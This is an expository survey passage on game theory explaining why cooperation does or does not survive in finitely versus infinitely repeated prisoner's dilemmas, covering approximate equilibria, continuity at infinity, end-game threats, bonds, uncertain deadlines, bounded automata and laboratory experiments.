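| Cooperate unconditionally in a fraction q of the rounds, then defect | 2qN | 2q | stays at 2q |
| Cooperate unconditionally throughout | 2N | 2 | stays at 2 |

A fixed total tolerance can make an equilibrium disappear as the game gets longer. If players tolerate a total loss of up to 10 points, unconditional cooperation is an equilibrium only in games of up to five rounds, because a player can gain 2 points per round by always defecting. In an endless game with geometric weights, that gain is 2/(1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.8 and 20 at δ = 0.9, so unconditional cooperation is an equilibrium only up to δ = 0.8.

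More patience destroys cooperation here, although it usually helps. No future reward depends on Ann's behaviour, so giving more weight to later rounds only increases what she can gain by exploiting Ben. The equilibrium at low δ is not very meaningful either, because ten points over five rounds is 2 points per round, which equals the entire temptation to defect.

The second row of the table, unconditional cooperation in the first five rounds, is more troubling. Like grim trigger, this strategy passes any average test if the game is long enough. But nothing deters Ann from defecting in those rounds, and in an endless game with δ = 0.9 she would gain about 8.2 points by defecting, or 0.82 on the normalised scale. A shrinking average gain therefore does not show that a strategy becomes an exact equilibrium when the game has no end.

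### When the distant future hardly matters

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a condition, called continuity at infinity, under which approximate equilibria of long finite games do lead to exact equilibria of the endless game. Let w(T) be the largest difference that play after round T could make to any player's payoff, valued at the start of the game. The game is continuous at infinity if w(T) goes to zero as T grows. Two sets of strategies that agree for long enough then give each player nearly the same payoff, however much they differ afterwards.

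As Mailath and colleagues note, it is sufficient that the players discount and that their payoffs per round are bounded. In the standard game, a player gets between 0 and 5 in each round. With geometric weights, the total difference that all rounds after T can make is therefore at most

w(T) = 5δᵀ/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, this is 0.74 points after round 40 and 0.0013 points after round 100. For any fixed δ below 1, it goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

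Discounting alone is not enough if payoffs can grow as fast as the discount weights shrink. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, two players can take or leave a surplus that grows over time, and the game ends once either takes it. A player who takes it alone in period t gets δ⁻ᵗ and the other gets nothing. If both take it at once, each gets δ⁻ᵗ − 1/2. Discounted to the start of the game, taking the surplus alone is worth 1 in any period, and taking it together in period t is worth 1 − δᵗ/2 to each player.

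If both players plan to take the surplus in some later period, either can do slightly better by taking it one period earlier, so the only Nash equilibrium outcome is that both take it immediately. But the gain from pre-empting the other in period t is only δᵗ/2 when valued at the start. With δ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, it is an ε-equilibrium for both to wait until period 38 when gains are valued this way. As the tolerance shrinks, they wait longer and their payoffs approach 1 each. In the limit they wait for ever and each gets 0, so either would rather take the surplus. The limit of these ε-equilibria is not an equilibrium because what happens after any given date can still change a player's payoff by 1.

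### The limit theorem

Fudenberg and Levine's 1983 theorem applies to endless games that are continuous at infinity. Stopping such a game after T rounds gives a finite game. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game if and only if it is the limit of perfect ε-equilibria of these finite games as T goes to infinity and ε goes to zero. Strategies converge if, after each history, the probability of each move converges. For pure strategies, this means that the move chosen after any given history eventually stops changing.

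The proof of the "only if" part starts with a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game and ends play after round T. No player could gain by deviating in the endless game, but the cut removes later payoffs that may have deterred deviation. Those later rounds could change a player's payoff by at most w(T), so a player can gain at most w(T) by deviating after the cut. The shortened strategies are therefore a perfect ε-equilibrium with ε = w(T), which goes to zero as T grows.

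Grim trigger needs much less than this bound. With δ = 0.9 and a cut after round 40, a player gains only the 0.033 points from defecting in the last round, compared with w(40) = 0.74.

The other half of the proof works by contradiction. Suppose the ε-equilibria converge to strategies that are not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Then after some history a player could gain a positive amount, say 0.4, by deviating from the limit strategies. Far enough along the sequence, three things hold:

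- The strategies are close to their limit for a long time, and later rounds hardly matter, so the payoff from following them is within 0.1 of the payoff in the limit.
- For the same reason, the payoff from the deviation is also within 0.1 of its payoff in the limit.
- The tolerance ε is below 0.1.

The first two points imply that the deviation already gains more than 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. But a player in one of these ε-equilibria can't gain more than 0.1 by deviating. The same contradiction arises for any positive gain, so the limit must be an exact equilibrium.

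This is why the first two strategies in the table above differ under geometric discounting. The gain from deviating from grim trigger goes to zero as the cut moves later, and grim trigger is an exact equilibrium of the endless game. With unconditional cooperation in the first five rounds, the gain from deviating stays at 8.2 points for every cut after round 5, so these strategies are no longer approximate equilibria once the tolerance is below 8.2.

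The theorem also explains why some games have one equilibrium in both their finite and infinite versions. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to share a sum, and each delay reduces its value. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the players have 40 rounds. Working backwards shows that a change in how they expect to share the sum in the last round changes the first proposer's share by at most 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. A small tolerance in the last round therefore hardly affects the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tolerance of 0.033 points for the last round can change the outcome of the other 39 rounds from permanent defection to full cooperation. This difference shows up in the approximate equilibria of the two finite games but not in the exact ones, since each game has only one subgame-perfect outcome.

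The tolerance ε has to be positive at each finite length. If it were zero, permanent defection would be the only equilibrium of every shortened prisoner's dilemma, and the only limit. The players must also value gains as of the start of the game. Mailath and colleagues point out that if players instead value a gain as of the round when they can take it, the "only if" part fails, because grim trigger then needs the same tolerance at every length.

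*Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) extended this approach beyond changes in the game's length. It gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies, which are often easier to analyse.

### Why long-run averages fail the condition

With equal weights and a fixed N, rounds after N don't matter, so each such game is continuous at infinity. The difficulty arises when N goes to infinity and players care about the average over ever more rounds. Suppose Ann and Ben cooperate for a million rounds, then either cooperate forever or defect forever. Their long-run average payoff is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the first million rounds are identical. Making the identical opening longer doesn't reduce this difference.

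The converse problem is that payoffs in any finite number of rounds do not affect the average. Under this criterion, cooperating unconditionally for five rounds and then defecting forever is an exact equilibrium of the endless game, because the 10 points Ann could gain by defecting in those five rounds do not change her average.

The one-shot deviation principle can also fail when players care only about their long-run averages. With this principle, we can usually check for subgame perfection by asking only whether a player could gain by changing a single move after some history. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) derive it from continuity at infinity. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate unconditionally forever. No single defection changes Ann's long-run average, so unconditional cooperation passes the test. But if she defects in every round, her average rises from 3 to 5.

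Geometric discounting runs into the same difficulty as δ approaches 1. The share of the total weight that comes after round T is δᵀ:

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| δ = 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| δ = 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In each row, the share falls to zero as the date gets later, so the game is continuous at infinity for any fixed δ. The share in each column rises to 100 per cent as δ approaches 1, so no single date is late enough for all values of δ. Along the diagonal, where the date gets later as δ rises, the share stays at about 37 per cent.

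Benoît and Krishna split a repeated game into a finite game followed by an "end-game". The end-game provides the threats that stop cooperation from unravelling, but its contribution to average payoffs must vanish. If the end-game is itself an endless repeated game, its total payoff may grow without limit as δ approaches 1. Their general theorem therefore takes T to infinity before taking δ to 1. They show that the order doesn't matter if the end-game's total payoff stays bounded as δ rises. Their method doesn't work for players who care only about long-run averages, because the end-game would then outweigh everything before it.

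### Two routes to complete patience

A player can become completely patient either as δ rises towards 1 in an endless game or as N grows without limit in a game with equal weights. For any given stream of bounded payoffs, if the average over the first N rounds approaches some number as N grows, the normalised geometric payoff approaches the same number as δ goes to 1, and the converse also holds.

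The payoffs possible in exact equilibrium still don't converge as patience increases. As δ approaches 1, players in the endless game can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above 1 each, while players in the game with equal weights get only 1 each, whatever N is.

Approximate equilibria bring the two routes much closer together. With any fixed average tolerance, patient enough players can sustain cooperation on both. But the tolerance plays a different part in each, as the least patience that grim trigger needs makes clear. In the endless game, the best deviation at δ below 1/2 is to defect immediately, which raises the normalised payoff by 2 − 4δ. Before a deadline it is still to defect in the last round, for 2/N:

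| Average tolerance ε | Endless game: smallest δ | Equal weights: smallest N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4875 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.4975 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.49975 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 0.5 | none |

In the endless game, the tolerance makes almost no difference. As it shrinks to zero, the required δ rises slightly to 1/2, the threshold at which grim trigger is an exact equilibrium. With a fixed deadline, a smaller tolerance requires a proportionally longer game, and no length is enough if the tolerance is zero. An analyst who uses an endless game to approximate a long finite one therefore assumes that players overlook small average gains, even if the endless model contains no tolerance.

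### One strategy for all high discount factors

A folk theorem for patient players allows them to use a different strategy for each value of δ. For example, they may need one punishment at δ = 0.95 and a slightly different one at δ = 0.96. Cavounidis and colleagues ask what remains if a single set of strategies has to be an equilibrium for every δ above some threshold. They call such a set a Blackwell equilibrium, after David Blackwell, who introduced the corresponding idea for individual decision problems in 1962.

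Grim trigger is a Blackwell equilibrium of the standard game because it is subgame-perfect for every δ from 1/2 on. Unconditional cooperation in the first five rounds is not, because a player can gain by defecting in those rounds at any δ. Blackwell equilibrium therefore captures behavior as δ goes to 1 while still counting payoffs from the early rounds, which a long-run average ignores.

For example, the requirement rules out tit for tat in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Against tit for tat, a player who cooperates loses 1 now and gains 2 in the next round, which is worth 2δ now. Tit for tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2, where the loss and the gain are equal after every history and a player is indifferent between all strategies. At δ = 0.51, a player strictly prefers to cooperate even when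 tit for tat prescribes a punishment, and at δ = 0.49, a player strictly prefers to defect. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a general result by Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) about strategies that react only to the opponent's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium in which at least one player uses such a strategy can withstand small changes in δ only if both players always defect.

Randomised punishments cause a similar problem in other games, because the later reward that keeps a punisher indifferent between two moves depends on δ. If one move earns the punisher 1 point less than the other, a reward in the next round must be 1.11 points at δ = 0.9 but 1.01 points at δ = 0.99.

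Cavounidis and colleagues prove that a folk theorem still holds if the players can see each other's moves. But players can use a randomised punishment only if the punishers are already indifferent, within the current round, between the moves they choose from. This restriction can make the worst available punishment milder and so reduce the range of payoffs the players can sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst punishment is to defect, so the restriction does not reduce that range.

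In the noisy prisoner's dilemma described earlier, random defections help to expose cheating. Mutual defection gives each player 0, while very patient players can each average up to 1 without randomising and about 1.04 with it. Equilibria that do not rely on the exact discount factor miss this extra 4 per cent.

Cavounidis and colleagues point out that the strategies suit players who are uncertain how long their relationship will last or what future interest rates will be. They also suit groups such as firms or political parties, whose members may differ in patience but can agree on the strategy if each is patient enough. Players still have to know that everyone's δ is above the threshold, and the theory doesn't determine which of the many remaining equilibria they should choose.

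Making a strategy robust to small errors about δ also doesn't help before a deadline, because players still know there is a last round. The corresponding requirement for equal weights would be that one rule is an exact equilibrium for every sufficiently large N. Both players would then have to defect in every round, because that is the only exact equilibrium outcome at each N.

### Horizons too long to tell apart

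A more radical proposal changes the number system players use to count rounds and payoffs. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, begin with a pile of a billion one-dollar bills, which almost nobody could distinguish from a pile with one more. They argue that ordinary arithmetic, in which the two amounts always differ, is a poor model of how people perceive very long games.

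Their framework uses Alternative Set Theory, developed by Petr Vopěnka. Besides the ordinary finite numbers, it has "huge" natural numbers that are larger than all of them. In one definition, two numbers of bounded size are indiscernible if they differ by less than 1/i for every finite i. Two numbers are also indiscernible if both are larger than every finite number.

Suppose the standard game has a huge number of rounds, N. If Ann defects in the last round against grim trigger, her average payoff rises from 3 to 3 + 2/N. The two averages are indiscernible, so Ann has no reason to defect if she compares them this way. She doesn't need a separate tolerance, because the difference already counts as zero in this number system.

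Backward induction fails for a related reason. If we start with cooperation in every round and replace it with mutual defection in the last round, then the last two rounds, and so on, each step lowers the average payoff by 2/N, which is too little for anyone to discern. After all N steps, the average has fallen noticeably, from 3 to 1. A large difference can be made up of steps that each seem to make no difference. Sakahara and Sato show that to guarantee backward induction, one has to rule this out by assuming a condition they call "huge transitivity". It requires that if each item in a huge chain is at least as good as the one before, the last is at least as good as the first.

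Sakahara and Sato also apply the framework to the centipede game and to Selten's chain store paradox. In the chain store game, a chain faces a possible competitor in each of many cities, one city after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than accommodating it, so the chain will accommodate in the last city and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. Intuitively, however, the chain should fight early to deter later competitors. They report new subgame-perfect equilibria that fit such intuitions better, though which ones appear depends on how the players view time and evaluate payoffs.

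The choice between total and average payoffs matters in the prisoner's dilemma too. If Ann applied the definition above to totals, she would compare 3N from lasting cooperation with N from lasting defection. Both are larger than every finite number, so she couldn't tell them apart. Averages avoid this, but they bring back the difficulty with unconditional cooperation. If Ann and Ben plan to cooperate unconditionally for five rounds and then defect, Ann could raise her average by 10/N by deviating, which is also indiscernible from zero.

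The theory doesn't give a length at which behaviour should change, either. Adding one round to a finite game always gives another finite game, so there is no first huge game. The last round is also a problem, as it is with an average tolerance, because Ann can easily tell 5 points from 3.

Benoît and Krishna had criticised a related view, Rubinstein's 1991 argument that an infinite game is the right model even for some short games with a known end, because players perceive them as infinite. They found it "rather curious" to assume that otherwise rational players see a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma this way. They added that an infinite game gives no particular reason to expect cooperation to break down near the end, although it typically does in observed play. Sakahara and Sato's argument is more plausible for a billion rounds than for twenty. It can explain why players ignore a distant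 deadline but, like Rubinstein's, it can't explain why they start to notice the deadline as it approaches.

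## What restores exact cooperation before a deadline

Before a known deadline, cooperation unravels because neither player has anything left to lose in the last round. Cooperation can be an exact equilibrium again if the players still have something at stake when that round comes. The stake can come from a second equilibrium in the stage game, a small deposit, or some doubt about whether the round really is the last, and it can be tiny compared with what the players earn over the whole game.

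### How large the threat must be

Benoît and Krishna leave the form of the end-game open and ask only how large a threat it contains. An end-game contains a threat of size M if it has one equilibrium for players who have behaved well and, for each player, another in which that player gets at least M less. Because each is an equilibrium, the players are willing to carry out the threat.

They prove that for every stage game there is a fixed M such that, if the end-game contains a threat of size M for all δ close to 1, a folk theorem holds for patient players in a long game. The required M doesn't grow with the number of rounds before the end-game.

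To see why a fixed threat is enough, suppose Ann and Ben play the standard game for 1,000 rounds with equal weights, and anyone who has defected loses 2 points afterwards. In round 1,000, a defector gains 2 points and loses 2, so both can cooperate. In round 999, a defector also loses the 2 points from cooperation in round 1,000, for a total loss of 4. In round 998, the total loss is 6. The outside threat is only needed to deter defection in the last round, because the prospect of losing later cooperation is enough to deter it in every earlier round.

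A threat of 1 point is enough to turn the approximate equilibrium described earlier into an exact one. In that equilibrium, the players finish with Ben cooperating alone in the second-to-last round and Ann alone in the last. The threat is that Ann loses a 1-point prize if anyone departs from this plan.

Adding more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't restore exact cooperation. An end-game made of such rounds has only one equilibrium outcome, so players can't use it to threaten punishment for earlier defection.

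### A stage game with a good and a bad equilibrium

The stage game itself can supply the threat if it has more than one equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben can also attack each other, which hurts the victim badly and gains the attacker nothing:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Attack** | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

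Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who attacks a defector gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a player who stops attacking gets −3 instead of −2. Each player gets 3 points less under mutual attack than under mutual defection, so the threat of moving to mutual attack is worth 3 points.

In a game of two rounds, Ann and Ben can now cooperate in the first. If both do, they defect in the second round, and otherwise they both attack. Cooperating in the first round gives Ann a total of 3 + 1 = 4, and defecting gives her 5 − 2 = 3. Either way, they play an equilibrium of the stage game in the second round, so the plan is subgame-perfect. With more rounds, all weighted equally, they can cooperate in all but the last.

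Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that a folk theorem holds for long finite games if every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Lones Smith (1995) showed that only one player needs two different equilibrium payoffs, provided that the threat against this player can be used to create a threat against a second, and so on for the remaining players. If only Ann cares which equilibrium follows, the choice of equilibrium can induce her to take an action that rewards or punishes Ben.

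The standard prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this remedy requires a different stage game. The threat in the example is also fragile, because mutual attack hurts both players. Once Ann has defected, she and Ben would both do better to ignore the defection and get 1 each in the second round. If they expect to do that, Ann has no reason to cooperate in the first round. Subgame perfection still allows the threat, because it requires only that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

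### Prizes, bonds and deferred pay

Money can create the threat without changing the stage game. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, two players repeat the stage game in which a player gains 3 points by defecting against a cooperator. At the start, they pay into a joint bank account, which grows with interest to 8 points by the end. Each player then announces how to divide it, and they get those shares if the announcements match and nothing otherwise.

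The 4–4, 8–0 and 0–8 divisions of the money are all equilibria. If Ann defects, the players can give all of it to Ben, so she loses 4 points, which is more than she gained by defecting. With δ = 0.9 and 40 rounds, each player has to deposit only about 0.05 points. The bank only compares the players' announcements, so it doesn't need to know how they have played. But punishing Ann requires her to announce a division that gives her nothing, and she can neither gain nor lose by refusing.

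The pot can be even smaller if players can cooperate by small amounts. Firms that choose how much to produce need only a penny to divide at the end, if they are patient enough and the game is long enough. The penny deters cheating on a slight cut in output, and that cut supports larger cuts in earlier rounds, as in the restraint game.

More frequent moves also reduce the required threat. If 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the payoffs for a whole year and the players move once a day, defecting on the last day gains only 2/365 of a point. Any pot, however small, can sustain cooperation if the players move often enough.

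Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees may work this way. It is worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to outweigh what the employee could gain by misbehaving at the end. Guilt can have the same effect. In the joint-account game, guilt equivalent to losing 3 points for betraying a partner after a long period of cooperation is enough.

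Younger colleagues can also provide the reward. Suppose everyone works for 20 rounds, and every ten rounds the older of two partners retires and is replaced. Both normally cooperate, but in her last round Ann defects while her younger partner still cooperates, which gives her 5 points. If she defected one round earlier, she would gain 2 points but then lose 4. Her partner accepts the payoff of 0 because he has ten more rounds to lose, including his own last round. This works only if newcomers know what happened before they arrived and the succession of partners has no known end.

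A performance bond is a more direct solution. In Eswaran and Lewis (1983), in *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding*, each firm makes a deposit at the start and gets it back with interest after the last round if all the firms have cooperated throughout. By the last round, the deposit must have grown to at least the gain from defecting. In the standard game, the initial deposit therefore has to be 2δᴺ⁻¹:

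| Number of rounds | Deposit, δ = 0.9 | Its value in the last round | Deposit without interest or discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.0005 | 2 | 2 |

The same deposit deters defection in every earlier round, provided that grim trigger would sustain cooperation in the endless game. There, a player who defects in round N loses later cooperation worth at least 2 points. The deadline removes that later cooperation, but with the deposit in place the defector loses 2 points anyway.

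Eswaran and Lewis emphasise that the required bond becomes arbitrarily small as the game gets longer, but this happens only because the deposit earns interest for longer. The value at stake in the last round stays at 2 points, and with equal weights and no interest, the deposit also stays at 2 points. For 40 rounds and δ = 0.9, the deposit is 0.033 points, which equals the tolerance that grim trigger needed when players discounted gains to the start of the game. With the bond, players need no tolerance because they would lose the deposit if they defected.

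Someone has to hold the deposits and observe whether the firms cooperate. An authority that can do this could also fine every defection directly. The bond is therefore most useful for measuring how little outside enforcement a long relationship needs.

Players can also fund the threat from their earnings during the game. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2025), in *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, design a schedule that holds back some of the players' earnings and pays them out later. Total payments must never exceed what the players have earned so far, and must equal it by the end. In each round, the payments still to come must be worth at least as much to a player as defecting.

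In one of their examples, the game has 15 rounds and no discounting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each player 3, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10. If the players use grim trigger, the schedule gives each of them 7 in rounds 1 to 13, 4 in round 14 and 10 in round 15. Defecting in round 15 also gives 10, so a player gains nothing by it. A player who cooperates in round 14 gets 4 + 10 = 14 over the last two rounds, while one who defects gets 10 + 3 = 13. The schedule gives each player a total of 105, the same as 15 rounds of cooperation at 7 per round.

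If the players instead forgive a first defection after a limited punishment, the schedule has to hold back more. It pays 7 for ten rounds and then 3, 11, 7, 4 and 10. A player who defected in round 12 could still expect cooperation to resume in rounds 14 and 15, so the remaining payments must be large enough to outweigh that benefit. The minimum length of the game rises from two rounds to six. Both schedules work only if payoffs are transferable, like money, and a player who defects forfeits the savings.

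### Doubt about the deadline

Cooperation can also survive without money or outside enforcement if the players don't share the same knowledge of the deadline. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) studies a game in which each player receives a number. One number is the true length of the game and the other is five less.

Suppose Ann's number is 20. Ben's number is then either 15, and the game lasts 20 rounds, or 25, and it lasts 25 rounds. Ann is certain that the game will end by round 25. But if Ben's number is 25, he thinks Ann's could be 30, in which case the game would last 30 rounds and she would consider 35 possible. Both players know that the game is finite, but no maximum length is common knowledge.

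If the true length is 20, Ben learns this when the game continues past round 15. He will defect in round 20, but he still cooperates in round 19. Ann doesn't know that round 20 is the last, so she will cooperate in it if he hasn't defected before. He would gain 2 points by defecting in round 19 but lose 4 in round 20.

If Ann cooperates in round 20 and the game ends there, she gets 0 instead of 1, but if it continues to round 25, cooperating gains her 10 points overall. She therefore cooperates unless she is almost certain that the game is about to end. As a result, both players cooperate until the second-last round, though mutual defection throughout is also an equilibrium.

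Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proves that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is enough to enable cooperation. With such a departure, a folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria holds for any stage game.

Neyman describes the departure as small in three ways. First, the players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds. Second, with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εN, where N is the length. This means that each player knows the length, knows that the other knows it, and so on for εN steps. Third, the length's deviation from its expected value is exponentially small. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, the chain of knowledge has ten steps. Backward induction would need a much longer chain to get from round 1,000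 to round 1.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners who each privately know their own exit time. The game ends when the first one leaves. A player who cooperates loses P and gives the partner R, which is larger than P. Each exit time is drawn using a constant chance 1 − δ of leaving after any round, and there is no other discounting.

If the exit times are independent, the partners can cooperate until one of them reaches their own last round. Suppose Ann will leave after round 50. In round 49, she knows that only one more round is possible, but Ben doesn't. If he is staying beyond round 50, he will cooperate in round 50 as long as she cooperates in round 49. The chance that he is staying is δ², so she gives up P now for an expected gain of δ²R. With P = 1 and R = 2, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.71. The threshold would be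 the same if neither player knew their own exit time.

This strategy fails if the partners are too likely to leave at the same time. If the probability of this, α, is at least (R − P)/(R + P), which is 1/3 in the example, the strategy is not an equilibrium for any δ. In round 49, Ann has to consider that Ben may also be planning to leave after round 50, in which case he will defect in round 50 whatever she does.

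Salmi constructs a different equilibrium for the case of strong correlation. Each partner cooperates for a long time and then starts to defect with some probability as their own exit approaches. A partner who keeps cooperating is therefore more likely to be staying, which gives the other a reason to cooperate too. For almost every α below 1, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as δ goes to 1.

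The probabilities in this equilibrium must make partners with different exit times indifferent at once. Salmi proves that such probabilities exist, but it is less clear how real partners would find them. The practical suggestion is that an organisation planning changes may preserve teamwork by informing employees privately, so that none can be sure what the others know.

In Salmi's model, the players know their exit times from the start. In *Three steps ahead* (Heller 2015), players instead learn the length of the game shortly before it ends. Until then, they are in the same position as players in an endless game. This is the model described earlier, in which players who look one step ahead coexist with players who look three steps ahead.

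A population that cooperates fully early in the game is unstable if everyone has the same foresight, because a player who looks one step further can defect one round earlier and do better. The mixed population is stable because short foresight also has an advantage. A one-step player loses a point by cooperating in the second-last round, but a three-step opponent who can see that this player is short-sighted cooperates for one more round.

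This advantage depends on how often players can observe each other's foresight. If they rarely can, being short-sighted brings too little benefit, and if they nearly always can, they compete to look further ahead and defect earlier. Other populations are also stable, including some in which everyone has the same foresight and play alternates between periods of cooperation and defection. If the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection, none of these other populations cooperates fully early in the game.

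### Doubt about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains why people cooperate in finite games by noting that players who know the deadline may still be unsure about each other. In Heller's summary, if one player may be committed to tit for tat and the other can't observe whether this is so, they cooperate until the last few rounds in every equilibrium.

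A calculation with grim trigger shows why a small doubt can matter so much. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Ben follows grim trigger automatically, and Ben knows she thinks so. Nobody has defected yet, and n equally weighted rounds remain.

If Ann defects now, both will defect from the next round on, so she gets at most 5 + (n − 1) = n + 4. If she instead cooperates until Ben defects, she gets 3n against an automatic Ben. Against a rational Ben she gets at least n − 1, because the worst he can do is defect immediately. Her expected total is therefore at least

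0.01 × 3n + 0.99 × (n − 1) = 1.02n − 0.99

This is more than n + 4 whenever at least 250 rounds remain, so Ann won't defect while that many are left. A rational Ben won't either, because defecting would reveal that he is rational and end Ann's cooperation. They therefore cooperate in at least the first 750 rounds of a 1,000-round game and at least the first 9,750 of a 10,000-round game. The calculation is crude and probably understates how long cooperation lasts. Ann's doubt can have this effect even if Ben is rational.

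It is hard to say what kind of player Ann should have in mind. Kreps and colleagues allow doubts about the other player's options, motivation or behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin later showed that for every outcome in the folk theorem, there is some kind of irrational player whose possible presence supports it. They thought this might be useful because one could judge an outcome's plausibility by the irrationality it requires.

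Benoît and Krishna show that this doesn't work, because a single kind of irrationality can support all of these outcomes. Their irrational player doesn't care about payoffs, so is willing to follow any rule. The irrationality needs to appear only near the end of the game, which is why they call it "senility".

In the standard game, suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance of becoming indifferent for the last 50 rounds. An indifferent player cooperates in those rounds if nobody defected earlier, and otherwise defects. Rational players always defect in those rounds. Against an indifferent opponent, a rational player gets 5 per round if nobody defected earlier and 1 if someone did. The expected difference is 0.01 × 4 × 50 = 2 points, just enough to deter defection before the final 50 rounds.

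### Players who cannot count to the last round

Doubts about the deadline and doubts about the other player both involve incomplete information. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) obtains cooperation without either kind of doubt, by limiting how complicated a player's strategy can be. The assumption that players can use any strategy, however complicated, is hard to take literally. Neyman writes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

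In this approach, each player chooses a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states, each of which prescribes a move. The current state and the other player's move determine the next state. The strategy "always defect" needs one state, and grim trigger needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

An automaton that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten states, even if the opponent always cooperates. If it returned to an earlier state during those nine rounds, it would repeat the same cooperative moves forever and never defect. So if both players in a ten-round game have between two and nine states, neither can make the first defection in the last round.

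Grim trigger is then an exact Nash equilibrium. A player can first defect no later than round 9, and doing so gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in round 10. The limit on states makes the existing threat of punishment sufficient, because a player can no longer wait to defect until no rounds remain for punishment.

However, seven binary digits of memory are enough to tell a hundred rounds apart, so most real players could count them. The later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* therefore allows automata large enough to count to the last round. In two-player games, a folk theorem holds as the game gets longer if both automata have at least as many states as there are rounds and the limit on at least one automaton's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially. The strategies must then be complicated enough to use up states that a player would otherwise need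 for counting.

### When time passes too fast to count

Players who can count rounds may still lose track if the rounds go by quickly. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris argue that this could explain cooperation in games where people can change their moves almost continuously. A player may know what to do in the last round but fail to do it at the right moment.

In this model, both players start with a default action, such as cooperation, which continues until a player changes it. A player who wants to act in a particular round may act one round early, on time, or one round late. If either player defects, both learn which round it is and defect until the end.

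Suppose Ann believes that the last round has come and considers defecting. There are three possibilities:

- If she is early, it is really the second-last round. She gains from defecting now but loses cooperation in the last round.
- If she is on time, she gains and loses nothing.
- If she is late, the game is already over and her move has no effect.

Without discounting, she therefore cooperates if

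P(early) × loss from one round of punishment ≥ [P(early) + P(on time)] × gain from defecting

In the example from the slides, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The gain is 1 and the loss is 3. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2/3, so Ann cooperates to the end.

The argument fails in the standard game, where the gain and the loss are both 2, because the right side is then larger whenever Ann has any chance of being on time. Being unsure of the time helps only if a player loses more from one round of punishment than she gains by defecting.

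Even when the condition holds, Cheikbossian and colleagues don't obtain a folk theorem. In pure strategies, the players either cooperate throughout or defect throughout, because any other plan unravels. Cooperation also requires both players to be unsure of the time, and each to know that the other is unsure. If one player knows exactly which round it is, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

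## How people cooperate under different horizons

In most laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people know which round will be the last, and many of them cooperate anyway. To learn whether the ending affects their choices, an experimenter has to change how the game ends while keeping its expected length the same.

### A known last round and a random ending

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), did this with two versions of the stage game:

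| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Ratio that grim trigger needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 10 | 1.17 |
| Game 2 | 75 | 45 | 100 | 10 | 0.83 |

In half of the sessions, a public random draw decided whether a game continued. The probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gave expected lengths of one, two and four rounds. In the other sessions, participants knew that games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Up to 60 people took part in a session. Nobody met the same partner twice, and participants were matched so that their behaviour could not affect how their later partners behaved. They earned a dollar for every 200 points.

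People cooperated in 9 per cent of their choices in one-round games and in 38 per cent when the continuation probability was 3/4. When the expected length was the same, they cooperated more with a random ending than with a known last round, even in round 1. In the last round of the fixed-length games, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games.

With a continuation probability of 1/2, the remaining-weight ratio is 1 in every round, so mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium under the payoffs of game 2 but not under those of game 1. Both players cooperated in almost 19 per cent of cases in game 2 and in less than 3 per cent in game 1. The difference is in the predicted direction, but participants usually failed to cooperate even in game 2.

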